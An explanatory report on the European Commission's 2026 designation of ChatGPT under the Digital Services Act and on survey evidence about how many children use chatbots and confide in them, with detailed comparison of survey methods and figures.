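# Children's use of AI chatbots and the EU's designation of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

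## The designation of ChatGPT and how children came into it

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers in conversation, run by the American company OpenAI. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated it a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets the duties of online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. The same day it designated the discussion site Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as very large online platforms (VLOPs). Designation puts a service in the DSA's strictest tier, which had not included an AI chatbot before. Providers in this tier must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society and submit to independent audits.

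The Commission designated ChatGPT at the end of the summer because enough people in the EU use its search function. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, and eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had each published work on children and chatbots that summer, but the designation was not a response to it. Children are one of the subjects that OpenAI now has to examine because of the designation.

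In this report, an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose chatbot for information and tasks. An AI companion is a chatbot that a company offers as a friend, partner or character, as Character.AI does. A child can also treat an assistant as a friend, and some surveys count assistants as companions when children use them that way. Confiding means telling a chatbot about worries, feelings or personal problems, or asking for advice on them. Children confide in assistants too. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* reported that they increasingly use assistants to seek advice and reassurance and to discuss sensitive personal issues. UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend* likewise describes young people relying on chatbots for advice, support and "sometimes relationships". A minor is anyone under 18, and "child" means the same unless a survey uses its own age range.

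### The user count

The DSA reserves its top tier for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, roughly one in ten of the population, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that all three services met this threshold, based on the user numbers they declared.

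OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT search for the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold, as the trade publication Search Engine Journal noted. Reddit declared 57.2 million users and Roblox 46.6 million. Only two search engines were already in the tier, Google Search with 364 million declared users and Microsoft's Bing with 119 million, so ChatGPT became the second largest of the three by declared users.

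The Commission does not count these users itself. It publishes the companies' figures and warns on its page of designated services that doing so does not prejudge any later assessment of how the companies calculated them. PPC Land (2026), a news site on digital advertising, highlights this caveat. A service can also lose its designation if its user count falls below the threshold. PPC Land gives the example of Stripchat, whose designation the Commission ended in May 2025, and notes that Roblox is only 1.6 million users above the threshold.

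Under a rule of this kind, evidence about harm does not affect designation. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* describes the designation as "a fairly simple calculation", and Search Engine Journal noted that it is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Commission did not need proof that ChatGPT had hurt a child, and a companion app with a few million European users would stay out of the tier however much it harmed children.

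The 159.1 million also covers only the use of ChatGPT for search, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv, according to PYMNTS. On that account, somebody who asks for help with an essay or talks about a bad day without triggering a web search is not counted. The total keeps rising, and OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. The company says it calculated this average solely to comply with the DSA and that nobody should rely on it for anything else. Neither figure is broken down by age, so they don't show how many European children use ChatGPT.

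### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The Commission could have acted much earlier if numbers had been the only issue. In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed an average of 120.4 million monthly users for ChatGPT search, and a Commission spokesperson said that an assessment had begun and that such services needed case-by-case analysis (Euronews, 2025). In February 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter of the year, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*. The Commission missed that target, and in April the spokesman Thomas Regnier was still telling reporters that officials were assessing the information, according to The News' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI's publication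 of the figure of about 159 million on 27 April revived the question of designation but did not settle it, as Brandstätter (2026) observed in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*.

The difficulty in designating ChatGPT was the definition of an online search engine. Article 3(j) of the DSA describes one as a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and that returns results in any format. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an essay on the constitutional law forum Verfassungsblog, called the quantitative case "unambiguous". It said the open question was whether a service that synthesises answers instead of listing links fits the definition, and urged the Commission to decide that it does.

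In August the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, with only a brief explanation. Its press release (IP/26/1772) describes ChatGPT as an AI system that can respond to users' prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is therefore "a hybrid service" that qualifies as an online search engine. The Commission classed Reddit and Roblox as online platforms because their users spread content to the public.

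In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) recall that in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to gain access to the web, they argued for classifying it as a search engine. OpenAI has since built search fully into the product. The Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, had both treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's ordinary duties for search engines since 2024. On that view, the designation moved ChatGPT up a tier within a category it already occupied.

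Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, is less comfortable with the designation. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Bassini points out that the DSA governs intermediaries, which handle other people's content and stay essentially neutral towards it. A chatbot generates most of its output itself. Bassini grants that the DSA's definition of a search engine allows results in any format, so a summary can count as well as a link, but adds that lawmakers settled these categories in 2022, before many people used generative AI to find information.

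This objection is weakest where ChatGPT summarises web pages and strongest where it answers without consulting any, as it may when a child confides in it. A child who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel at home is hardly searching "all websites", and it is not certain that the new duties cover that conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the chat interface does not necessarily search the web and that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They compare Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. They add that OpenAI must assess risks from its service and "related systems", which may well include the chat function. Bassini leaves open whether the Commission will apply the law to the search features or to the whole service, noting that the decision names simply "ChatGPT" although the user count concerned search. The Commission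 says that it gains powers to investigate the functionalities behind each service and, "where applicable, any related system". Those powers could extend to ordinary chat, but the Commission has not said that it will use them that way.

### Where minors enter

The Commission's announcement mentions children only in its list of what the three companies must now do. The companies must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning risks to society that arise from the design or use of a service. The Commission names six areas: the spread of illegal content, harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The well-being area also covers children, since they are among the users.

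This is standard wording, and the Commission used the same sentence for a search engine, a discussion site and a game. The risks come from the DSA itself, so minors would have been listed even if no child had ever used ChatGPT. The full press release contains no survey, no incident involving a child and no estimate of how many users are under 18. In it, Virkkunen refers to the services' "large impact on our citizens and society" but does not mention children.

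OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, which the Commission says means "by January 2027". Some reports, including Hajdari's and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), gave the deadline as the end of November, but that is only three months after the decision.

Press reports mostly covered the same points. Hajdari's report for Euronews lists the protection of minors as one of several duties. *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026), published by the German broadcaster DW, also lists it, but reduces the Commission's six areas to three: illegal content, protection of minors and users' mental health. This shortening is harmless in a news report, but it makes the decision look much more like a child-protection measure than the original does. The Next Web instead treated minors as mainly an issue for Roblox, which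 has a young audience, and saw elections and public security as OpenAI's harder task.

Neither these articles nor the longer analyses by PPC Land, Bassini, and Vermeulen and Lemoine cite UNICEF, eSafety or Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children and media. The three organisations' work does overlap. For instance, eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026) cites Common Sense Media among its sources on the risks of chatbots, which include emotional overreliance. But these links between studies of children have no bearing on why the Commission designated ChatGPT.

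People outside the Commission had nevertheless been linking chatbots' risks to children with gaps in the DSA for about a year. In September 2025, Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* that chatbots faced growing scrutiny over children while the DSA and Britain's Online Safety Act left them in "a regulatory grey zone". The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2026), a campaign group, made the most direct link in slides of May 2026. It cited a Finnish teenage boy who had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing of three classmates, and recommended that the EU designate large standalone chatbots as VLOSEs. The Commission designated ChatGPT as one three months later, but its published reasons do not draw on the group's argument, and it had opened its assessment seven months before the slides appeared.

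### The summer of 2026

Children's use of chatbots and the designation of ChatGPT are easy to treat as one story because the events happened so close together. In the last week of June, the polling firm YouGov questioned 970 French children aged 11 to 17, and a sample of parents, about their use of generative AI. On 30 June, UNICEF published a brief on children and chatbots. In July, a special panel reporting to the European Commission counted AI companions among the digital services that may endanger minors' safety and development. The first firm news about the designation came on 30 July. According to *ChatGPT, Roblox set for the EU's strictest platform rules* (Stan, 2026), the Commission planned to designate ChatGPT and Roblox as soon as August.

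eSafety published its full report on 3 August. Among Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, a fifth reported potentially inappropriate or harmful interactions and about a third had shared personal or potentially sensitive information. On 18 August OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The designation followed thirteen days later, and the Commission's announcement does not refer to the new product.

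These events did not start the designation procedure, although their order can suggest that mounting evidence led to the decision. OpenAI had reported user numbers more than twice the threshold the previous October, and the Commission had started its assessment that month. The press had already reported the plan to designate ChatGPT by the time eSafety's full report appeared. Public worry about children may have made officials keener to finish, but nothing they published supports this.

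The Commission did take up children's attachment to chatbots soon afterwards, in a separate proposal. The EU KIDS Act, presented on 17 September, is a proposed law on minors' access to online services, including chatbots. Virkkunen said then that chatbots and assistants would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, as reported in Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. In *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, Galissaire (2026) also compares the proposal with the French survey from June, asking whether the planned rules fit the way children use AI.

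## How many children use chatbots, and how surveys count them

OpenAI's user count has no breakdown by age, so figures on children have to come from surveys. Few of the surveys circulating in 2026 cover the EU. UNICEF's figures cover ten countries, none of them EU member states, eSafety surveyed Australians, and Common Sense Media found that 72% of American teenagers have used AI companions.

The survey results also differ widely. eSafety put the use of AI companions at 8%, a ninth of the American figure. Estimates of how many children use generative AI (software that produces text, images or other content on request) range from 18% in one country to a barely credible 100% in another. Some of this variation is real, but much of it comes from whom the researchers asked, when they asked and what they counted.

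### The EU Kids Online survey

The best evidence on children's chatbot use in the EU comes from EU Kids Online (2026), a network of academic researchers that has studied children's internet use since 2006. Between April and November 2025, its national teams surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries, using a questionnaire designed for schools. Fourteen of the countries are EU members, and the others are Norway, Serbia and Switzerland.

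The children read a short explanation of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini, DALL-E and Midjourney as examples. They then ticked what they had used generative AI for in the past month, from a list of seven purposes plus "something else". Anyone who ticked at least one option counted as a user, and 72% did. DALL-E and Midjourney are image generators, so the figure covers slightly more than chatbot use.

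The most common uses were for schoolwork. Of all the children surveyed, 35% had used AI to summarise or explain a longer text and 33% to write essays or stories for school. A quarter had asked for recommendations on what to do, watch or buy, 16% had made images or videos, and 15% had talked about their worries. Children selected 1.4 purposes on average. A child who used AI once counts as much towards the 72% as one who uses it every evening, and EU Kids Online gives no figures on frequency.

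The average also hides a very wide spread between countries:

| Country | All aged 9–16 (%) | Aged 9–10 (%) | Aged 15–16 (%) | Ticked "something else" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | 100 | 100 | 100 | 54 |
| Austria | 94 | 88 | 92 | 45 |
| Belgium | 89 | – | 92 | 34 |
| Italy | 89 | 70 | 98 | 28 |
| Serbia (non-EU) | 88 | 76 | 91 | 38 |
| Portugal | 85 | 69 | 91 | 23 |
| Slovakia | 79 | 59 | 90 | 28 |
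| Croatia | 78 | 38 | 91 | 19 |
| Poland | 78 | 100 | 82 | 43 |
| Malta | 69 | 57 | 88 | 12 |
| Luxembourg | 65 | 29 | 88 | 25 |
| Finland | 62 | – | 72 | 39 |
| Estonia | 61 | 39 | 81 | 25 |
| Norway (non-EU) | 59 | 24 | 84 | 19 |
| Switzerland (non-EU) | 53 | 21 | 80 | 20 |
| Spain | 47 | 25 | 71 | 12 |
| Ireland | 40 | 9 | 65 | 6 |
| Average | 72 | 45 | 86 | 29 |

EU Kids Online points out that countries differ mostly in how many younger children use generative AI. By age 15 or 16, roughly two thirds or more use it in every country. At 9 or 10, 9% use it in Ireland and 70% in Italy. The researchers suggest that school systems, parents' rules, public debate and the availability of tools explain the pattern, but they base this on experience with earlier technologies and have not tested it. Girls use generative AI slightly more than boys (74% against 70%), as do children who see their families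 as better off compared with those who see them as poor (75% against 70%). Both gaps are small compared with those between ages and countries.

Several figures in the table may be unreliable. The table shows 100% of Czech children aged 9 to 16 using generative AI in a single month, which is hard to believe, and EU Kids Online does not comment on the result. Czech rates for particular purposes are unremarkable. For example, 39% had used AI to write essays or stories, compared with 42% in Croatia, where 78% used AI overall. The 100% result may have arisen because Czech children who ticked nothing were counted as non-responses, which the researchers exclude from their percentages. Leaving out Czechia would lower the average by less than two percentage points. Poland's 100% for the youngest group is based on 43 children, and the Austrian and Croatian figures for that group are based on even fewer.

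In Finland, 39% ticked "something else", more than twice the share for any listed purpose, so a large part of the Finnish rate may come from unidentified uses. EU Kids Online thinks some of these answers reflect AI built into products that children already had, such as Google's search results and Snapchat's chatbot, My AI.

The 72% figure is probably a little high for the whole age range, because the sample includes too few young children. Head teachers in several countries worried about parents' reactions and were reluctant to let the youngest pupils take part, and Belgium and Finland could not cover them. As a result, 9- and 10-year-olds make up only about a tenth of the sample. Giving the four age bands equal weight lowers the average to about 68%.

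The researchers also weighted every country as if it had supplied 1,000 children, except Malta, which they set at 250, so Luxembourg counts as much as Spain in the average. A simple average of the 14 member states is 74%, so leaving out the three non-members changes little. An average weighted by population would depend heavily on Italy (89%), Poland (78%) and Spain (47%), whose figures differ widely.

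### What is missing for the EU

The survey does not cover thirteen member states, including Germany and France, the two largest. Fifteen German teenagers took part in a separate set of 244 interviews that EU Kids Online held in 15 countries. The interviewers recruited only young people who had used generative AI at least occasionally, so the interviews cannot show how common use is. Among those interviewed, ChatGPT was by far the most used product, and almost everyone had tried it or at least heard of it. The survey results do not include rates for individual products, so the number of children in the EU who use ChatGPT is unknown.

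*What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026), a survey of teenagers and parents in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain for Common Sense Media, found that 38% of teenagers use AI daily or most days. Common Sense Media (2026) put daily use at 49% in Denmark and 28% in the Netherlands, neither of which took part in EU Kids Online. The sample seems to have been small. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank, lists it as 557 people. If it was evenly divided, that would be about 140 per country, with a margin of error of around eight points either way for each. Sampling error of that size would not explain the gap between Denmark and the Netherlands, but it could explain smaller differences.

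In early 2026, Ipsos BVA polled people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland for the French privacy regulator CNIL and the insurer Groupe VYV, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). Many of the respondents were adults, so the poll's overall percentages cannot be read as figures for minors. YouGov's June survey covered only children, but only in France.

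Most children in the EU over about 11 probably used generative AI during a one-month period in 2025, mainly for schoolwork. These surveys can't support a precise EU-wide percentage.

### The surveys from outside the EU

The surveys behind the other well-known figures differ in how they found children and in what they asked them.

eSafety, as a regulator, ran its Australian survey as part of its own research programme. It recruited children through their parents from a commercial online panel, set quotas for age, sex, region and other characteristics, and weighted the results to match the population. Panel members are volunteers, though, and eSafety warns that quotas cannot correct for the ways in which volunteers differ from everybody else. Children saw a list of named apps and marked those they had ever used and those they had used in the past four weeks. Seventy per cent had used ChatGPT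 at some point and 56% in the past four weeks. Copilot and Gemini, the next most common assistants, reached 20% each. Use of any assistant rose from 64% of those aged 10 to 12 to 87% of teenagers.

UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* draws on Disrupting Harm, a project that UNICEF runs with Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT International, with funding from Safe Online. UNICEF and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed households in Armenia, Brazil, Colombia, the Dominican Republic, Jordan, Mexico, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Pakistan and Serbia. They sampled only children who use the internet. They asked whether the children had ever used AI, gave six products as examples, and included "I don't know what artificial intelligence is" as a possible answer. Between 18% and 50% of the children had used AI, depending on the country. In the countries with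 the lowest rates, many children did not know what AI was. Only 12% of parents had used AI.

The strongest American sample comes from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. Ipsos reached the teenagers through parents on a panel that it recruits mainly by random sampling of home addresses, so people cannot sign themselves up. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that about three in ten teenagers use chatbots daily, and that 59% use ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 9% Character.AI. Pew Research Center (2026) later reported the same teenagers' most common uses, which were searching for information (57%) and schoolwork (54%), much as in Europe.

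Common Sense Media has run two American surveys, both with support from philanthropic donors. The 72% figure comes from *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). The research institute NORC at the University of Chicago did the fieldwork, drawing about two thirds of the teenagers from a random-sample panel and the rest from a volunteer one. The newer survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), covers AI use more broadly and includes children from the age of 9. Its most prominent result, that 86% use AI, is based on a definition that includes the summaries above Google's search results, which children can see without choosing to. The share who had used a chatbot was 67%. Common Sense Media also campaigns, and when it released the 2025 survey it was backing legislation to ban AI companions for minors. This is a reason to look closely at its definitions, though it does not make its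 data wrong.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Children | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Kids Online | April–November 2025 | 25,592 aged 9–16, 17 European countries | Generative AI, past month | 72% |
| eSafety | February–March 2026 | 1,950 aged 10–17, Australia | An AI assistant, ever | 78% |
| | | | An AI assistant, past four weeks | 65% |
| | | | An AI companion, ever | 8% |
| UNICEF | Ended early 2025 | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 in each of ten countries | AI, ever | 38% (average) |
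| Faverio and Sidoti (Pew) | September–October 2025 | 1,458 aged 13–17, US | Any chatbot, ever | 64% |
| Common Sense Media, 2025 | April–May 2025 | 1,060 aged 13–17, US | An AI companion, ever | 72% |
| Common Sense Media, 2026 | March 2026 | 1,204 aged 9–17, US | A chatbot, ever | 67% |

Surveys of richer countries give fairly similar figures for children's use of chatbots and assistants. Between 64% and 78% of children have used one at some point. The past-month figures, 72% in Europe and 65% in Australia, are close given that the European one includes image generators. UNICEF's average is far lower, partly because its countries are generally poorer and its fieldwork was earlier. The figures for AI companions conflict.

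### AI companions: 72% or 8%

eSafety never asked children whether they had used an AI companion. It asked which apps they had used, and its researchers then sorted the apps according to how companies market them. Character.AI is sold as company, so it went in the companion column, where it led with 5%. ChatGPT is sold as a tool and went in the assistant column, even for a child who talks to it every night as a friend.

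Common Sense Media instead gave teenagers a definition and let them decide what counted as a companion. It described companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", as quoted in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). Examples included Character.AI and Replika, but also ChatGPT and Claude when used this way. The survey then asked how often teenagers interacted with AI companions, and the 72% includes everyone who did not answer "never".

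eSafety's other questions make it possible to estimate what this difference is worth. If every assistant counted as a companion, the Australian figure would be 79%, which is the share of children who had used either kind of tool. The definition is therefore big enough to account for the whole gap. But Common Sense Media meant to count ChatGPT only when teenagers used it as a companion, and eSafety asked about that too. Half of its assistant users had used one for something personal or social, which is 39% of all the children surveyed (0.78 × 0.50). Including users of companion apps brings this to about 43%. That is a generous count, since it takes in questions about physical health. On a narrower one, limited to hanging out, role play and flirting, 28% of assistant users qualify, or 22% of all children.

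Reclassifying ChatGPT by use would raise eSafety's 8% to between 22% and 43%. That would account for at least a fifth, and perhaps just over half, of the 64-point gap between the two surveys. The Americans were older, but age explains little of the rest, because eSafety's equivalent figure for teenagers alone is only 10%.

A more likely explanation is that many American teenagers read the definition loosely. Common Sense Media told them that the survey was not about homework helpers, but it acknowledges that some may have counted ordinary use of ChatGPT anyway. Its results support this. When asked how they use or view AI companions, 46% of the teenagers called them a tool or program, while 33% chose some kind of social interaction or relationship. A few months later, Pew found that only 64% of American teenagers used any chatbot, eight points below Common Sense Media's figure for companions.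 Companion users cannot actually outnumber chatbot users, and the gap is about twice the margin of error that Common Sense Media reports.

The numbers are much smaller when surveys ask what teenagers use chatbots for, without using the word "companion". In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for casual conversation. In a survey that was also for Common Sense Media, Della Volpe and colleagues asked teenagers in the four EU countries what they use AI for, and 5% said companionship.

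The Australian 8%, by contrast, may be too low. eSafety recruited children through their parents, and it acknowledges that children may hide their use of companion apps because of the stigma or because they don't want a parent to know. A bigger problem is that it separates companions from assistants by how they are marketed, though it notes that the two are coming to offer the same features. The 8% is a rough measure of how many children have tried a dedicated companion app, but it is far too low as a measure of how many treat a chatbot as company, and the 72% is far too high. Common Sense Media's 33% of teenagers and the 22% derived from eSafety's data are better guides to that, and they are much closer together than 8% and 72%.

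### Shares of users and shares of children

A second source of confusion is a percentage's base, the group it is calculated from. Researchers often ask detailed questions only of children who have already said they use AI, so the results describe only those users. Headlines can easily omit this condition.

One of UNICEF's key takeaways mentions "one in ten turning to it for advice about things that worry them". The exact figure is 11%, and it is a share of the children who use AI. On average, those users are 38% of the internet-using children surveyed. Multiplying the two gives the share of all internet-using children:

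0.38 × 0.11 ≈ 0.042

That is about 4 in 100. The sample included only children who are online, so the share of all children in these countries must be lower.

The result is approximate because both inputs are averages over ten countries, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Take two invented countries. In one, 50% of children use AI and 21% of those users ask it about worries; in the other the figures are 18% and 1%. The averages are 34% and 11%, and multiplying them gives 3.7%. Working out each country first gives 10.5% and 0.2%, an average of 5.3%. If the country with many users is instead the one where few ask about worries, the true average falls to 2.1%. In general, with *u* for the share using AI and *a* for the share of users seeking advice,

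mean(*u* × *a*) = mean(*u*) × mean(*a*) + cov(*u*, *a*)

where the covariance, the last term, is positive if countries with more users also have more advice-seekers among them. The brief does not give both figures country by country, so nobody can work out this term from it. "Roughly 4 in 100" is as far as the numbers go.

UNICEF's own comparisons also mix percentages with different bases. The brief describes its 11% of AI users as similar to the result of a Brazilian study, in which 10% of internet-using children had discussed personal problems with generative AI. As a share of all internet-using children, the UNICEF figure is about 4%, less than half the Brazilian one. The brief also says that the 35% and 33% EU Kids Online found for the two school tasks are lower than the 60% of UNICEF's AI users who get help with homework. But the European percentages are shares of all children. On that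 base, UNICEF's figure is about 23%, lower than both.

Common Sense Media's 2025 release lists some one-in-three findings that refer to all teenagers alongside others that refer only to companion users. The 34% who had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did are a share of companion users, equal to about 24% of all teenagers (0.72 × 0.34). This calculation doesn't need the kind of correction described above, because both percentages come from the same sample. eSafety gives both figures in one case, reporting that 20% of users, or 16% of all children, use these tools at least daily.

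### Growth while the surveys were in the field

Serbia is the only country in both the UNICEF and the EU Kids Online surveys, and the two results differ widely. UNICEF found that at most 50% of Serbian internet users aged 12 to 17 had ever used AI, while EU Kids Online found that 88% of Serbian children aged 9 to 16 had used it in the past month. The younger age group and shorter period should both have made the EU Kids Online figure lower.

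Timing explains part of the difference. UNICEF notes that its fieldwork ended in early 2025, which it puts at about a year before the European research, and that use has probably grown since. The surveys also used different methods. UNICEF asked a single yes-or-no question in a household survey, whereas EU Kids Online explained what generative AI was and then offered a list of things a child might have done with it. Such lists help children remember what they have done, and a child who would not claim to have "used AI" may well tick "summarise or explain a longer text". The gap in Serbia is therefore too large to attribute to growth alone.

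Chatbot use appears to be rising more slowly in the United States, but still quickly. In autumn 2025, Pew found that 57% of those aged 13 and 14 and 68% of those aged 15 to 17 used chatbots. In March 2026, Common Sense Media found that 71% of those aged 13 to 15 and 77% of those aged 16 and 17 had used them. If the two surveys' questions were equivalent, that would be a rise of around ten points in half a year, but the questions differ slightly. OpenAI's count of ChatGPT search users in the EU, which covers all ages, grew by more than half in about a year.

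Growth this fast can also affect comparisons within a single survey. EU Kids Online's fieldwork lasted eight months, so children in a country that surveyed schools in November had more time to start using chatbots than children in one that did so in April. Some of the difference between Ireland and Italy could come from the survey dates, although the researchers do not publish rates by month. The last children answered a year ago, and the European figures are probably higher now.

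## What children confide in chatbots, and what it does to them

Roughly one child in six in the European, Australian and British surveys has talked to a chatbot about worries or feelings. Headline figures are usually higher because they count only children who use chatbots or include milder kinds of personal use. The effects of confiding in chatbots are much less certain, because nearly all the trials and follow-up studies recruited adults. The main study that followed adolescents over time collected its data in 2022, when hardly any of them could have used ChatGPT.

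### What children talk about

eSafety gives the most detailed breakdown. Of the Australian children who had used an assistant or companion, 54% had done so for at least one personal or social reason. A third had asked what to do in a situation, and a third had asked about their physical health. Smaller shares had talked about feelings or challenges in their lives (22%), sought advice on mental health or wellbeing (20%), hung out or chatted about their interests (17%) or role-played (12%). Among teenagers, 7% had flirted with a chatbot or treated it as a romantic partner. The 54% therefore includes a child who once asked about a sore knee, and the 22% is a clearer measure of confiding.

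Older children ask chatbots for more advice. A quarter of users aged 16 or 17 had asked about mental health, compared with 16% of those aged 10 to 12. The share who had talked about feelings was 21% to 23% in every age group, but it varied far more with children's circumstances. Among users with a diagnosed mental health condition, 35% had talked about feelings, compared with 20% of users without a disability, and 39% had sought mental health advice, compared with 18%. Sexually diverse teenagers were more likely to have talked about feelings than their straight peers (37% against 21%), although only 86 sexually diverse teenagers answered.

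Most of these conversations take place on ordinary assistants because many more children use them. In the survey, 49% of ChatGPT users had used it for something personal. Children used assistants more for advice and companions more for socialising, but they talked about feelings at similar rates on both (20% on assistants and 23% on companions).

In the EU Kids Online survey, 15% of children had talked to generative AI about their worries in the past month, the same share as had talked to it about physical health or fitness. The share for worries ranged from 3% in Ireland to 24% in Italy. Fewer children use AI in Ireland, which explains part of the gap, but even among AI users the figures were about 8% in Ireland and 27% in Italy. In Belgium, where as many children use AI as in Italy, only about 11% of users had talked about worries. EU Kids Online concludes that generative AI is not yet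 a dominant source of emotional support for most children, but some of the teenagers it interviewed had turned to chatbots for company when they were lonely or worried.

*Me, myself and AI* (2025) draws on a British survey of 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, run by Internet Matters, an online-safety non-profit founded by British broadband companies. Of the children who used chatbots, 23% had sought advice from one, 35% said that talking to one was like talking to a friend, and 12% said they used chatbots because they had no one else to speak to. Among users whom Internet Matters classes as vulnerable, because they receive support for special educational needs or have a health condition that requires professional help, 50% said it was like talking to a friend and 23% said they had no one else to speak to.

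The telecoms company Vodafone paid for the other poll and used it to promote a campaign about chatbots. The research firm Censuswide questioned 1,000 children aged 11 to 16, according to The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots*. Of those who had used a chatbot, 31% said it was like a friend, and a third had shared something they would not tell their parents, teachers or friends. A fifth had turned to one for help with worries and anxieties. The organisations behind both polls benefit from striking results, but their figures for friendship are close.

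The surveys also agree fairly well on confiding once they share a base. Figures with an asterisk are calculated from the published ones.

| Survey | What children had done | Share of AI users (%) | Share of all children surveyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Kids Online | Talked about worries, past month | 21* | 15 |
| eSafety | Talked about feelings or challenges, ever | 22 | 17* |
| Vodafone poll, in The Star | Sought help with worries and anxieties | 20 | 16* |
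| Internet Matters | Sought advice of any kind | 23 | 15* |
| UNICEF's ten-country survey | Sought advice about worries | 11 | 4* |

The figures for friendship need more caution, because a child can agree that using a chatbot is *like* talking to a friend without regarding the chatbot as one. When Internet Matters asked children why they had talked to chatbots, 16% of vulnerable users and 4% of the others said they wanted a friend. The overall figure was roughly 7%, a fifth of the share who agreed that it was like talking to a friend.

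It is unclear whether the 12% with no one else to speak to is a share of chatbot users or of all the children surveyed. Internet Matters describes the children who were asked as chatbot users but counts 990 of them, nearly its whole sample, although only 64% of children used chatbots. If the 12% refers to users, it equals about 8% of all children, but if almost everyone answered, it is close to 12%. Children could also agree with the statement for different reasons. One 14-year-old boy in the organisation's focus groups liked chatbots for times when all his friends were offline or out. He is in a very different position from a child with no friends, but both could agree that they had no one else to speak to.

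In the United States, about one in three teenagers who use AI companions told Common Sense Media that they had chosen to discuss important or serious matters with the AI instead of a person. This finding comes closest to showing that chatbots replace people, but it doesn't show how often this happened or whether the teenagers would have told anybody without a chatbot. In the same survey, 80% of teenagers put real friendships first, and half distrusted advice from AI.

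### How a chatbot invites confiding

Researchers commonly point to five features of chatbots: they are always available, seem private, sound warm, remember earlier chats and tend to agree with the user. An experiment with minors supports the claim about warmth. The evidence for availability and privacy is mostly the reasons children give. The case for memory and agreement rests largely on argument.

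**Availability.** A child who is upset at midnight may not want to wake a parent, but a chatbot replies within seconds. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) adds that companions cost little or nothing and that users needn't worry about annoying them by returning too often. Children give similar reasons. A 17-year-old girl told Internet Matters that she asks ChatGPT when she doesn't want to "bug somebody else" with a problem. Such accounts don't show how much less children would confide if chatbots were unavailable at night.

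**Apparent privacy.** Talking to a chatbot can seem private because no person seems to be listening, and a child who admits something embarrassing doesn't see anyone's face change. Among the chatbot users eSafety surveyed, 12% had wanted to ask about something private or embarrassing and 10% had wanted to talk without being judged. In the Vodafone poll, 17% said that speaking to the technology felt safer than speaking to a person. These answers are direct evidence of why some children confide in chatbots, though only a minority of users gave them. The conversations aren't actually private, because the messages go to the company that runs the chatbot.

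**Human-like warmth.** In *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025), 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student tells a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas. One chatbot used a "relational" style, with first-person sympathy and promises of support. The other gave similar advice in a "transparent" style, keeping a neutral tone and mentioning that AI has no feelings. Participants rated each chatbot on five-point scales.

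Style had its largest effect on emotional closeness, which averaged 3.62 for the relational chatbot and 2.83 for the transparent one. This was a large effect, with style accounting for a quarter of the variation in closeness that the other factors in the analysis did not explain (partial eta squared of 0.25). The effects on trust, liking and how human the chatbot seemed were small (0.02 to 0.04), and ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. Of those who stated a preference, 67% chose the relational chatbot, 14% chose the transparent one, and the rest liked both equally.

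Children who preferred the relational chatbot reported more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents rated their family relationships about half a standard deviation lower. Symptoms of depression did not differ between the groups. Only about 35 children preferred the transparent chatbot, so the estimates of these differences are imprecise.

Kim and colleagues showed that a few sentences of sympathy are enough to make children of this age feel closer to a chatbot. It is reasonable to guess that this closeness leads to confiding, but none of the children talked to a chatbot during the experiment, and the study did not measure whether anyone would have told it more. The sample was also unusual, because 58% had used a companion app, compared with 8% in eSafety's survey.

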